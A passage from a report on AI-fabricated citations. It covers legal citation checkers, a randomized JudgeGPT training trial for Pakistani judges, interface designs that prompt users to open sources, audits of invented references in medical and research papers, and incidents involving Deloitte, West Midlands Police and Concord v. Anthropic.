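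These gaps also cause false alarms. The test set included 132 correct citations that CourtListener could not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% of them as false, GPT-5 flagged 25% and Claude Code flagged 11%. The weaker models seem to have treated a failed search as proof that the case was fake.

GPT-5 often looked for other evidence. When it could not find *Walters v. Benedict College*, which the brief cited by its Westlaw number, it searched the web, found a federal court document that cited the case with the same number, and accepted the citation. It was right, but this method is risky because genuine court documents also mention *Varghese*, a notorious fake.

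Claude Code searched for the judgment itself by name or contents. Finding it would be better evidence that the case exists, but would leave the Westlaw number unchecked.

A lawyer with a Westlaw subscription can settle most of these doubts in a minute. A self-represented litigant may get the same warnings from a free checker and have no way to tell which are false. Liu and colleagues therefore argue for free public access to all case law. That access would need to include official page numbers, because no one can complete the fourth step using a judgment that lacks them.

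### Training judges in Pakistan

Training could help people use AI for tasks where mistakes are easier to catch. *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) reports the largest experiment on this. The researchers built JudgeGPT, an assistant for Pakistan's trial courts, and randomly assigned 1,559 judges from 118 courts to three groups.

JudgeGPT runs on OpenAI's GPT-4 models and searches a collection of 128,292 judgments and 943 statutes. It adds the ten best-matching passages to the judge's question, with instructions to cite only the cases supplied. Footnotes in the answer link to the passages.

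The judges with targeted training attended six 90-minute online lectures over three weeks and practised on judicial tasks. They learned to check sources and to watch for invented citations. The other two groups took a general course on technology and law, and only one of them received JudgeGPT. The table shows how much more each group with access used the tool than the group without it.

| Group | Judges | Extra logins | Extra prompts |
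|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeGPT and targeted training | 1,197 | 56 | 212 |
| JudgeGPT and general course | 180 | 10 | 25 |
| General course only | 182 | – | – |

Targeted training also led judges to ask JudgeGPT more often to summarise or improve text, and less often to answer open legal questions, which the course had warned were especially likely to produce hallucinations. This is encouraging because a judge can check a summary against the document in front of her, while an answer to an open question may send her looking for a case that doesn't exist. But across both groups with access, about a fifth of the prompts still asked JudgeGPT to do a substantial part of the judging, such as working out the right decision or writing an order with little input from the judge.

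Courts with more trained judges also resolved more cases. The first group of judges received JudgeGPT and targeted training in March 2024, and made up about 20% of the judges in the median district. Mehmood and colleagues estimate that such a district resolved 1,848 more cases a year than it would have with no trained judges, equal to 6.3% of the average of about 29,200.

This estimate doesn't separate the effect of training from the effect of access to the tool. The court data end in December 2024, before the two groups on the general course started in February 2025, so the researchers compared districts by how many judges they had from the first group, all of whom received the tool and the training together. The three-way comparison shows that training increased use of the tool, but not that training caused the extra cases.

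The effect is also surprisingly large. If 20% of the judges produced a 6.3% rise for the whole district, those judges must have resolved about 32% more cases on average. Yet trained judges logged in an average of only about 60 times in their first 40 weeks. The result holds up when the researchers randomly reshuffle the assignments 1,000 times, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but one year of data is limited evidence of the effect's size.

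### Whether quality fell

Mehmood and colleagues measured quality in three ways and found no fall. One measure was the number of appeals per 1,000 resolved cases to other judges within the trial courts, which fell by less than 1% of the average. Reversals by higher courts would be a better test, but those may take years.

They also analysed about 4,000 opinions that judges had submitted through the courses. Opinions by judges who had JudgeGPT contained more text that a detector classified as AI-generated. The opinions' length, readability and number of legal arguments did not change significantly.

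A GPT model compared the clarity, presentation of the facts, legal reasoning and overall quality of opinions each judge wrote before and after the course. It rated the later opinion higher in about 59% of comparisons for judges with targeted training and 42% for judges without JudgeGPT. Two experienced Pakistani lawyers checked a sample without knowing which opinion was which. Their combined assessment matched the model's 70.6% of the time, about as often as they agreed with each other (73.0%).

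None of these measures shows whether the cited cases exist or support the point. A well-written paragraph built on a misread judgment could score higher than a clumsy but accurate one, and litigants may not appeal over a citation they never looked up. The judges may therefore have cited more false or irrelevant authority even though measured quality did not fall. The researchers already have the opinions, so someone could check this by reading the cases cited in a random sample of opinions from each group.

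Training about hallucinations doesn't guarantee that people will catch them. The physicians in the Pakistani diagnosis trial had all taken a 20-hour course on AI, but planted errors in ChatGPT's recommendations still lowered their scores.

### Better legal work with AI

Banning AI from legal work would avoid some of these errors but also give up its benefits. *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) reports an early randomized trial in which GPT-4 made law students much faster but improved their legal analysis only slightly and inconsistently.

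Schwarcz and other colleagues tested newer tools in *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025). In the trial, 127 law students from Michigan and Minnesota did six tasks, such as writing to a client, drafting a contract and analysing a complaint (Michigan Law Quadrangle, 2025). They each did two without AI, two with o1-preview, an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers, and two with Vincent, a legal tool that searches for sources first. The researchers assigned the tools to tasks at random.

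This time both quality and speed improved significantly. LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025) quotes the researchers as calling this the first empirical evidence that AI tools can "consistently and significantly enhance the quality" of lawyers' work across realistic tasks. The participants were students, and a partner with twenty years' experience may gain less, but the result weakens the case for a blanket ban like the one in Neals's chambers. A good memo with one invented case can still get a lawyer sanctioned, so part of the time saved should go into checking.

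### Designs that get people to open the source

AI companies often present citations as a safeguard. FedScoop's *Use of Perplexity, ChatGPT behind error-ridden orders, federal judges say* reports that after Wingate disclosed that a clerk had used Perplexity, the company advised users to check its answers and added, "This is why we invented citations in AI". The company also said that its answers had been 1.84% inaccurate that day. A figure like that can reassure a law clerk, but she can't use it to determine whether the order she is drafting is accurate.

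*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which people relied less on wrong AI answers when the answers listed sources, even though they opened a source only 22–28% of the time. The experimenters had chosen those sources for their quality, so the names alone may have helped people judge the answers. In a legal brief, a respectable name can mislead, because a real Supreme Court case may not say what the AI answer claims, and readers have to follow the link to find out.

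Warren and colleagues made the evidence easier to reach. They asked 208 people to review an AI system's verdicts, some deliberately wrong, on eight factual claims. Two evidence documents were one click away on the same screen. Participants rated the evidence as the most useful information whether the AI was right or wrong, but they used it less when the system also gave a fluent explanation. Those who trusted the system more relied more on its explanations and less on the evidence. If lawyers behave the same way, those who trust the AI most will be the least likely to open the judgment, although they most need to.

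The wording of the question shown to users may matter too. In early trial sessions, the researchers asked participants whether each claim was true, and participants often read the evidence and ignored the AI. The researchers wanted them to consider the AI's output, so they asked instead whether to use its prediction or do more research. A legal tool could make the opposite change, replacing "Accept this citation?", which draws attention to the AI's answer, with "Which sentence on this page supports your claim?", which users can't answer without looking at the court's judgment.

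Several designs could encourage lawyers to read the source:

| Design | What the lawyer has to do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Badge, accuracy figure or list of sources | Nothing | Can reassure without any reading |
| Link to a retrieved passage | Click and read | Easy to skip; the passage may lack context |
| Link to the cited page in the full judgment | Click and read | Easy to skip |
| Passage first, AI summary afterwards | Form a view before seeing the AI's | Slower |
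| Required selection of the supporting sentence | Find the words that support the claim | Slower; a careless user can pick any sentence |

JudgeGPT's footnotes are an example of the second design. Each one opens a passage of about 1,000 tokens, or several hundred words, which is much better than a bare case name. But a passage that short may contain only one side's argument or a lower court's ruling that the judgment goes on to reverse. Readers could check for this if the footnote opened the passage inside the full judgment.

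The fourth design is a form of cognitive forcing, in which people must make their own judgment before they see the AI's. It suits citations because a lawyer who reads the passage before the AI's summary is less likely to read the summary's interpretation into it. But it takes longer, so it makes most sense for the authorities that an argument depends on.

These designs need testing on lawyers. Williams points out that good reliance on AI can be measured by how often people accept correct output and how often they catch incorrect output. A trial could give lawyers the same draft, with planted misreadings, in different interfaces and record both rates. Without such evidence, Williams argues, legal institutions fall back on procedures such as training requirements and checklists. New York's court system, for instance, approves AI tools for its judges and staff. Approval means only that a tool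 is technologically safe, but a busy clerk could easily take it to mean that the tool is also suitable for a particular task.

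## The same substitution in medicine, research and government reports

When a lawyer cites a fake case, the other side has a reason to look it up. Doctors, researchers and consultants usually have no such opponent, so whether anyone notices an AI error in their work depends more on luck. The best figures are for research, and they suggest that most invented references get past both preprint websites and journals. The evidence from medicine is thinner, and for consulting, policing and expert testimony it consists mainly of single incidents.

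### Doctors and AI answers

The primary sources in medicine are mostly studies of patients, such as drug trials. No doctor can read the trials behind every treatment, and committees write clinical guidelines partly so that doctors don't have to. Relying on a guideline is usually not substitution, because the doctor has no duty to read each study behind it.

AI tools now offer doctors summaries that no committee has reviewed. One of the most popular, OpenEvidence, answers clinical questions with references and is free for qualified medical professionals. *Utility of the Medical Knowledge AI Copilot, OpenEvidence* reports more than a million queries a day. The tool's appeal is convenience, and an article titled *OpenEvidence* praises it for giving doctors evidence "without needing to spend hours sifting through articles".

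OpenEvidence's chief executive calls it a search engine rather than an "answer engine" because it always provides sources, according to *OpenEvidence*, a review by Martyniuk and McNeil (2026). But doctors are using it to find sources only if they open the cited papers instead of stopping at the answer. The journal article *Where Evidence‐Based Medicine Meets AI* advises them that they are responsible for vetting the sources, but doctors don't have to sign anything like a Rule 11 certification.

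*Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias* tested whether AI systems' citations exist, using questions about surgery for a birth defect. Two reviewers classified every citation. The table omits a few citations that were only partly verifiable or gave no reference.

| System | Citations | Verifiable | Fabricated | Vague mention of a guideline |
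|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | 47 | 47 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40 | 3 | 0 | 34 |
| DeepSeek | 39 | 4 | 13 | 20 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 33 | 5 | 5 | 21 |
| Zhipu Qingyan | 17 | 0 | 4 | 10 |

OpenEvidence did much better than the others, though 47 citations are too few to rule out a fabrication rate as high as about 6%. The reviewers counted any article they could not retrieve as fabricated, so a few of these may be real. None of Gemini's citations were fabricated, but most were too vague for a doctor to look up.

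The test measured only whether the sources exist, not whether they support the answers. Authors were misquoting real medical papers long before chatbots, so a perfect score is only partly reassuring.

Error rates also depend heavily on the definition. *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean* examined 500 answers about orthodontics from five models. It found at least one hallucination in 89.8% of the answers when citations that the researchers could not assess were counted as hallucinations, and in 74.2% when they were not. Sixty-nine answers had citations but no verified ones. These answers included 143 DOIs, the permanent identifiers that publishers register for articles. The most solid finding is that none of the 143 was registered.

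These studies tested AI systems, not doctors, so they can't show how often doctors open the cited papers. In the earlier experiment that Warren and colleagues describe, participants seldom opened a source. Doctors may be more careful than those participants, but they are also short of time.

Cao is more optimistic and ranks clinical medicine as the field where checking has held up best, because mistakes can harm patients. But Cao's examples are AI-written discharge summaries and similar notes, which a doctor can compare with the chart of a patient she may remember. She has no such advantage with an answer about a trial she has never read. Even when a doctor reviews AI output, she may miss the errors, as the experiments with planted errors showed.

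If a doctor acts on a wrong summary, probably nobody else will see the answer she relied on. A patient who gets worse might have worsened anyway. The error could therefore never be noticed, although this is an inference from how medicine works, not a measurement.

### Fabricated references in research papers

Researchers publish their reference lists, so anyone can check them in bulk. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references from about 2.5 million papers. The papers came from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles, and from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, where researchers post papers before peer review.

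The researchers searched for each title in two large databases and found 95.1% of them. They then used a language model to remove items that were not academic works, and searched again with more accurately extracted titles. That left 1.54% unmatched, which they looked up in Google Scholar.

A title that was still missing could be fake, but it could also be a real work that the databases don't cover. The researchers therefore did not label individual references. They estimated how far the unmatched share had risen since before language models came into wide use:

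$$\text{hallucinated share} \approx u_{\text{now}} - u_{\text{before}}$$

where *u* is the share of references that nobody could match. By August 2025 the increase was 0.39 percentage points on arXiv, 0.21 on bioRxiv, 0.27 in PubMed Central and 1.91 on SSRN, which hosts papers in the social sciences, law and humanities. If those trends continued to December, the four collections gained about 147,000 hallucinated references in 2025.

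Subtracting the earlier rate removes ordinary false positives, as long as they stayed equally common. The estimate would be too high if, for example, authors started citing more reports that databases don't index. But papers with more signs of AI in their wording also had more unmatched references, which supports the researchers' interpretation.

The method can also miss invented references that other authors have copied, because it counts a title as real if Google Scholar shows several papers citing it. Scientists copied misprinted references long before AI, so some will probably copy invented ones too.

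An audit in *The Lancet* applied a stricter test to 97.1 million references that had a DOI or a PubMed number. If the identifier led to a different paper, the researchers searched four databases for the cited title and called the reference fabricated if none had it, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*. The Decoder's *AI hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines* gives the total as 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers.

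The share of PubMed-indexed papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025. In the first seven weeks of 2026 it was one in 277, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026).

The detection system's precision was 91%, so perhaps 360 of the 4,046 it flagged as fake are real. The researchers did not estimate how many fakes it missed. They also could not determine what caused the fakes, which might be AI, deliberate misconduct or "paper mills" that produce fake research for sale, according to Practical Neurology.

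The two studies' estimates of the scale differ widely. Zhao and colleagues estimate 8,140 hallucinated references in PubMed Central for August 2025, twice what the *Lancet* audit found in 38 months. The audit could detect a fake reference only if it had an identifier, and many probably don't, so its total is best read as a minimum. The larger estimate depends on the baseline. Both studies show a steep rise, so the trend is much more certain than the scale.

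Computer science conferences show the same trend. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) found hallucinated references in 20 papers (0.28%) at the main computational linguistics conferences in 2024 and in 275 (2.59%) in 2025. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) analyses 100 fabricated citations that GPTZero, a company that makes detection software, collected from NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. The citations came from 53 accepted papers, and 66% were complete inventions, according to *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026). These examples show that reviewers miss fakes, but not how common fakes are.

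Less experienced authors seem to be more at risk. On arXiv, papers with hallucinated references had senior authors who had published 62% fewer papers before 2023 than comparable authors. Pfefferkorn found something similar among lawyers, most of whom came from small firms, but had no such comparison group.

### Existing checks and new penalties

Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of the nonexistent references submitted to arXiv get past its moderators, who don't systematically check reference lists. The researchers also traced 2,241 bioRxiv papers with unmatched references to their published versions in journals, where 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained. In law, by comparison, CorMedix's lawyers found the false quotations in Judge Neals's opinion within 22 days.

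Peer reviewers could look up every reference, but they are judging whether the paper's argument and results are sound, and they gain nothing by finding a fake in its list of 60 references. Cao cites an examination of 300 submissions to ICLR 2026, another AI conference, in which at least 50 contained fabricated citations that three to five reviewers had missed.

Automatic tools could check references, but the free ones raise too many false alarms. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tested five free tools on 104 references, 33 of which had problems such as a wrong title or a dead identifier. Each tool found between 18 and 32 of the 33 faulty references, but also flagged between 20 and 53 of the 71 good ones.

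The most sensitive tool, RefChecker, found 32 fake references and wrongly flagged 36 real ones. At those rates, if 27 of 10,000 references were fake, as in PubMed Central, it would flag about 26 of the fakes and 5,060 real references. The test was small and may have used unusually difficult documents, but even with a far lower false-alarm rate, most of the references flagged for editors would be real.

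*Testing Our Foundations* (2026) checked 464 suspicious references in computing education papers by hand and confirmed only 30 as hallucinated. Confirmed cases at the field's main conference still rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

ACL 2026, a computational linguistics conference, checked the final versions of accepted papers and found that more than 100 cited nonexistent work. Its organisers issued a statement on rejecting such papers without review, and arXiv has announced bans for researchers who use hallucinated references, according to Badalova and Mayr. The *Lancet* researchers want journals to check references automatically at submission and to screen papers they have already published.

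It is less clear whether an invented reference counts as research misconduct, which usually means fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct* rules out plagiarism because the cited work doesn't exist, so nobody's work has been stolen. Fabrication normally concerns data, and citations usually count as data only in a review that draws its conclusions from the papers it cites, where an invented one would distort the result. Treating only those cases as misconduct seems sensible, though it leaves most invented references to lighter penalties.

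### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In December 2024, Australia's employment department hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the computer system behind its rules for people on welfare benefits. Deloitte dated its final report July 4, 2025. According to Accounting Times, Chris Rudge, a welfare researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report attributed invented works to his colleagues.

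A journalist wrote to the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations on August 22, seven weeks after the date on Deloitte's report. The query, included in the department's *Documents released under FOI*, lists two nonexistent books attributed to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, one of them cited on five pages. It also lists a nonexistent journal article and a real article under the wrong title. Deloitte cited the real article to support principles for designing software, but it is about conditions on welfare payments.

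Deloitte (2025) explained the errors in a letter to the finance department. Its staff had used ChatGPT and the firm's own AI platform for two tasks at the end of the project, one of which was to "complete and format" the citations. A model asked to complete a citation may predict the missing details. Crawford had written blog posts with titles similar to those of the invented books, so the AI may have turned real posts into fake books.

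For the other task, the staff gave the AI an existing summary of a court case to shorten, and the shortened version contained errors.

Deloitte's accounts of its own checks are hard to reconcile. In September it wrote that staff had reviewed the AI output, correcting some errors and missing others. In Deloitte's *Apology* (2025), sent in October, the chief executive wrote that appropriate review processes "were not followed". Deloitte also claimed to have told the department what had caused the citation errors. The department had agreed to the use of AI for analysing computer code, but it wrote that nobody had told it AI caused those errors.

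The department demanded that Deloitte return the final payment of A$97,587. CFO Dive reports that Deloitte refunded the money, which was about 22% of a contract worth roughly A$440,000. Deloitte corrected the report and stood by its findings. Standing by them may be reasonable if they rested mainly on the computer code, but readers can't easily tell which conclusions depended on the cited scholarship.

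### A football match that never took place

In October 2025, West Midlands Police advised Birmingham's safety advisory group on a match between Aston Villa and the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv. The group decided on October 16 that no Maccabi fans should attend. On October 24 the police gave the group a written report that described Maccabi's most recent match in Britain as one against West Ham in November 2023, but no such match took place.

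Cooke, the chief inspector of constabulary, investigated for the government and reported the findings in *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (2026). Craig Guildford, the chief constable of West Midlands police, told Cooke that the force had not used AI for its report, and repeated this to members of Parliament on January 6, 2026. Another interviewee told inspectors that the match came from a Microsoft Copilot search and called it "an AI hallucination". Guildford later acknowledged this in a letter to MPs, according to Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error*.

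The police did not mention the fake match when they briefed the group on October 16. But Cooke wrote that the inaccuracies would already have been in the commanders' minds when they recommended the ban. The group also planned to use the written report for "a wholly fresh consideration of the issue".

The report also exaggerated violence by Maccabi fans in Amsterdam in 2024. For example, it described fans throwing members of the public into a river, while Dutch police said one Maccabi supporter had been thrown into a canal. The force already had official Dutch reports confirming this. Cooke blamed confirmation bias, meaning officers gave too much weight to evidence that fitted what they already believed.

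The Home Affairs Committee, a group of MPs, saw confidential evidence that some of the key claims about Amsterdam also came from a Copilot query. Its report, *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), concluded that the force had failed to do "even basic due diligence". Confirmation bias may have contributed, since people rarely check an answer they expected.

This error passed from person to person much as Judge Wingate's did. The police watchdog, the IOPC, alleges that a staff member took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. A senior officer then put together the report, and Guildford may have overseen it. In August 2026 the IOPC was investigating these three and two other officers but had not decided whether anyone had a case to answer. Guildford had stepped down in January, according to the Coventry Observer's *Ex-West Midlands Police Chief Handed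 £57,800 on Departure*.

The report was not meant for the public, but somebody leaked it, and *The Sunday Times* questioned its accuracy on November 23, a month after the police wrote it. Most football matches attract no such attention, so a similar error in an ordinary police briefing could easily go unnoticed. Police have also used AI in court statements, which have more direct legal consequences. IBTimes UK's *UK Police Were Found Using AI in Court Statements* (2026) reports that police in England and Wales paused this use in June 2026 because of concerns about accuracy.

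### A real article with an invented title

In *Concord v. Anthropic*, music publishers are suing the AI company Anthropic over song lyrics. The two sides disagreed about how many of its chatbot's conversations Anthropic should hand over as a sample. Anthropic's expert, Olivia Chen, cited a statistics article in a declaration filed on April 30, 2025. At a hearing 13 days later, the publishers' lawyers told the judge that the article did not exist and that its supposed authors had never worked together.

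In *Declaration of Ivana Dukanovic Related to ECF No. 365* (2025), Dukanovic, one of Anthropic's lawyers, gave a sworn explanation of a citation error. A colleague had found a real article through Google. Dukanovic gave the link to Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, and asked for a formatted citation. Claude returned the right journal, year and link but the wrong title and authors. The lawyers who checked the citation opened the link, confirmed that the article supported Chen's point and corrected the page numbers, but did not notice that the title was wrong.

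According to Dukanovic, both Chen and the lawyers had read the article, so this was not substitution. A false citation therefore doesn't prove that nobody read the source.

In Concord Music's *Publishers' Response to Dukanovic Declaration Related to ECF No. 365* (2025), the publishers questioned how Claude could have ignored the details of the linked article and asked the court to exclude Chen's whole declaration. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Joint Discovery Submissions* (2025), the judge called the citation "a plain and simple AI hallucination" but accepted that a person had found a real article. She struck out only one paragraph, but wrote that the error undermined the declaration's credibility.

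The ruling on the sample may have hurt Anthropic most. Anthropic had proposed a 25% margin of error and the publishers 5%, and a smaller margin requires a larger sample. The judge chose about 11.3%, which required Anthropic to hand over five million records. She cited the damaged credibility as a factor, but both experts had accepted that anything from 10% to 25% was statistically valid, so she might have chosen the same figure anyway.

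### How the fields compare

| Field | Public record | Motivated checker | Named signer | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court filings | Usually | Opposing lawyers | The lawyer | Fines, removal from the case, discipline |
| Expert testimony | Usually | Opposing lawyers | The expert | Evidence struck out, lost credibility |
| Medical decisions | No | Rarely anyone | The treating doctor | Possible lawsuit or discipline if a patient is harmed |
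| Research papers | Yes | Nobody in particular | The authors | Rejection or a ban from arXiv |
| Consulting reports | If the client publishes them | Academics and journalists, by chance | The firm | Partial refund (Deloitte) |
| Police briefings | Not normally | Journalists and MPs, after a leak | Senior officers | Misconduct investigation, undecided (West Midlands) |

Research is the only one of these fields with measured rates of fake citations across large parts of the field, and with an estimate of how many survive review. In medicine, small tests on narrow topics have checked whether the citations some AI systems give exist. The entries for consulting and policing each rest on one main incident, and other firms and police forces may behave differently.

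The idea that an opponent speeds up detection also rests on incidents. The publishers' lawyers needed at most 13 days, while a newspaper took a month to question the police report and a journalist took seven weeks to write about Deloitte's. That order fits the idea, but three cases can't establish it, and the comparison leaves out errors that nobody has found. Having an opponent is also no guarantee, since both sides' lawyers filed hallucinations in *Withers*.

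Zhao and colleagues argue that science is the best case, because its references are easy to look up, and that hallucinations are probably more common in legal filings and government reports. They may be right about government reports, where many claims, like the one about the West Ham match, are not citations that readers could check against a database. It is less clear whether they are right about law. Lawyers often need a paid database to look up a case, but their opponents have a strong reason to do it. Without an audit of randomly chosen court filings, nobody can tell whether fake citations are more common in briefs than in scientific papers.
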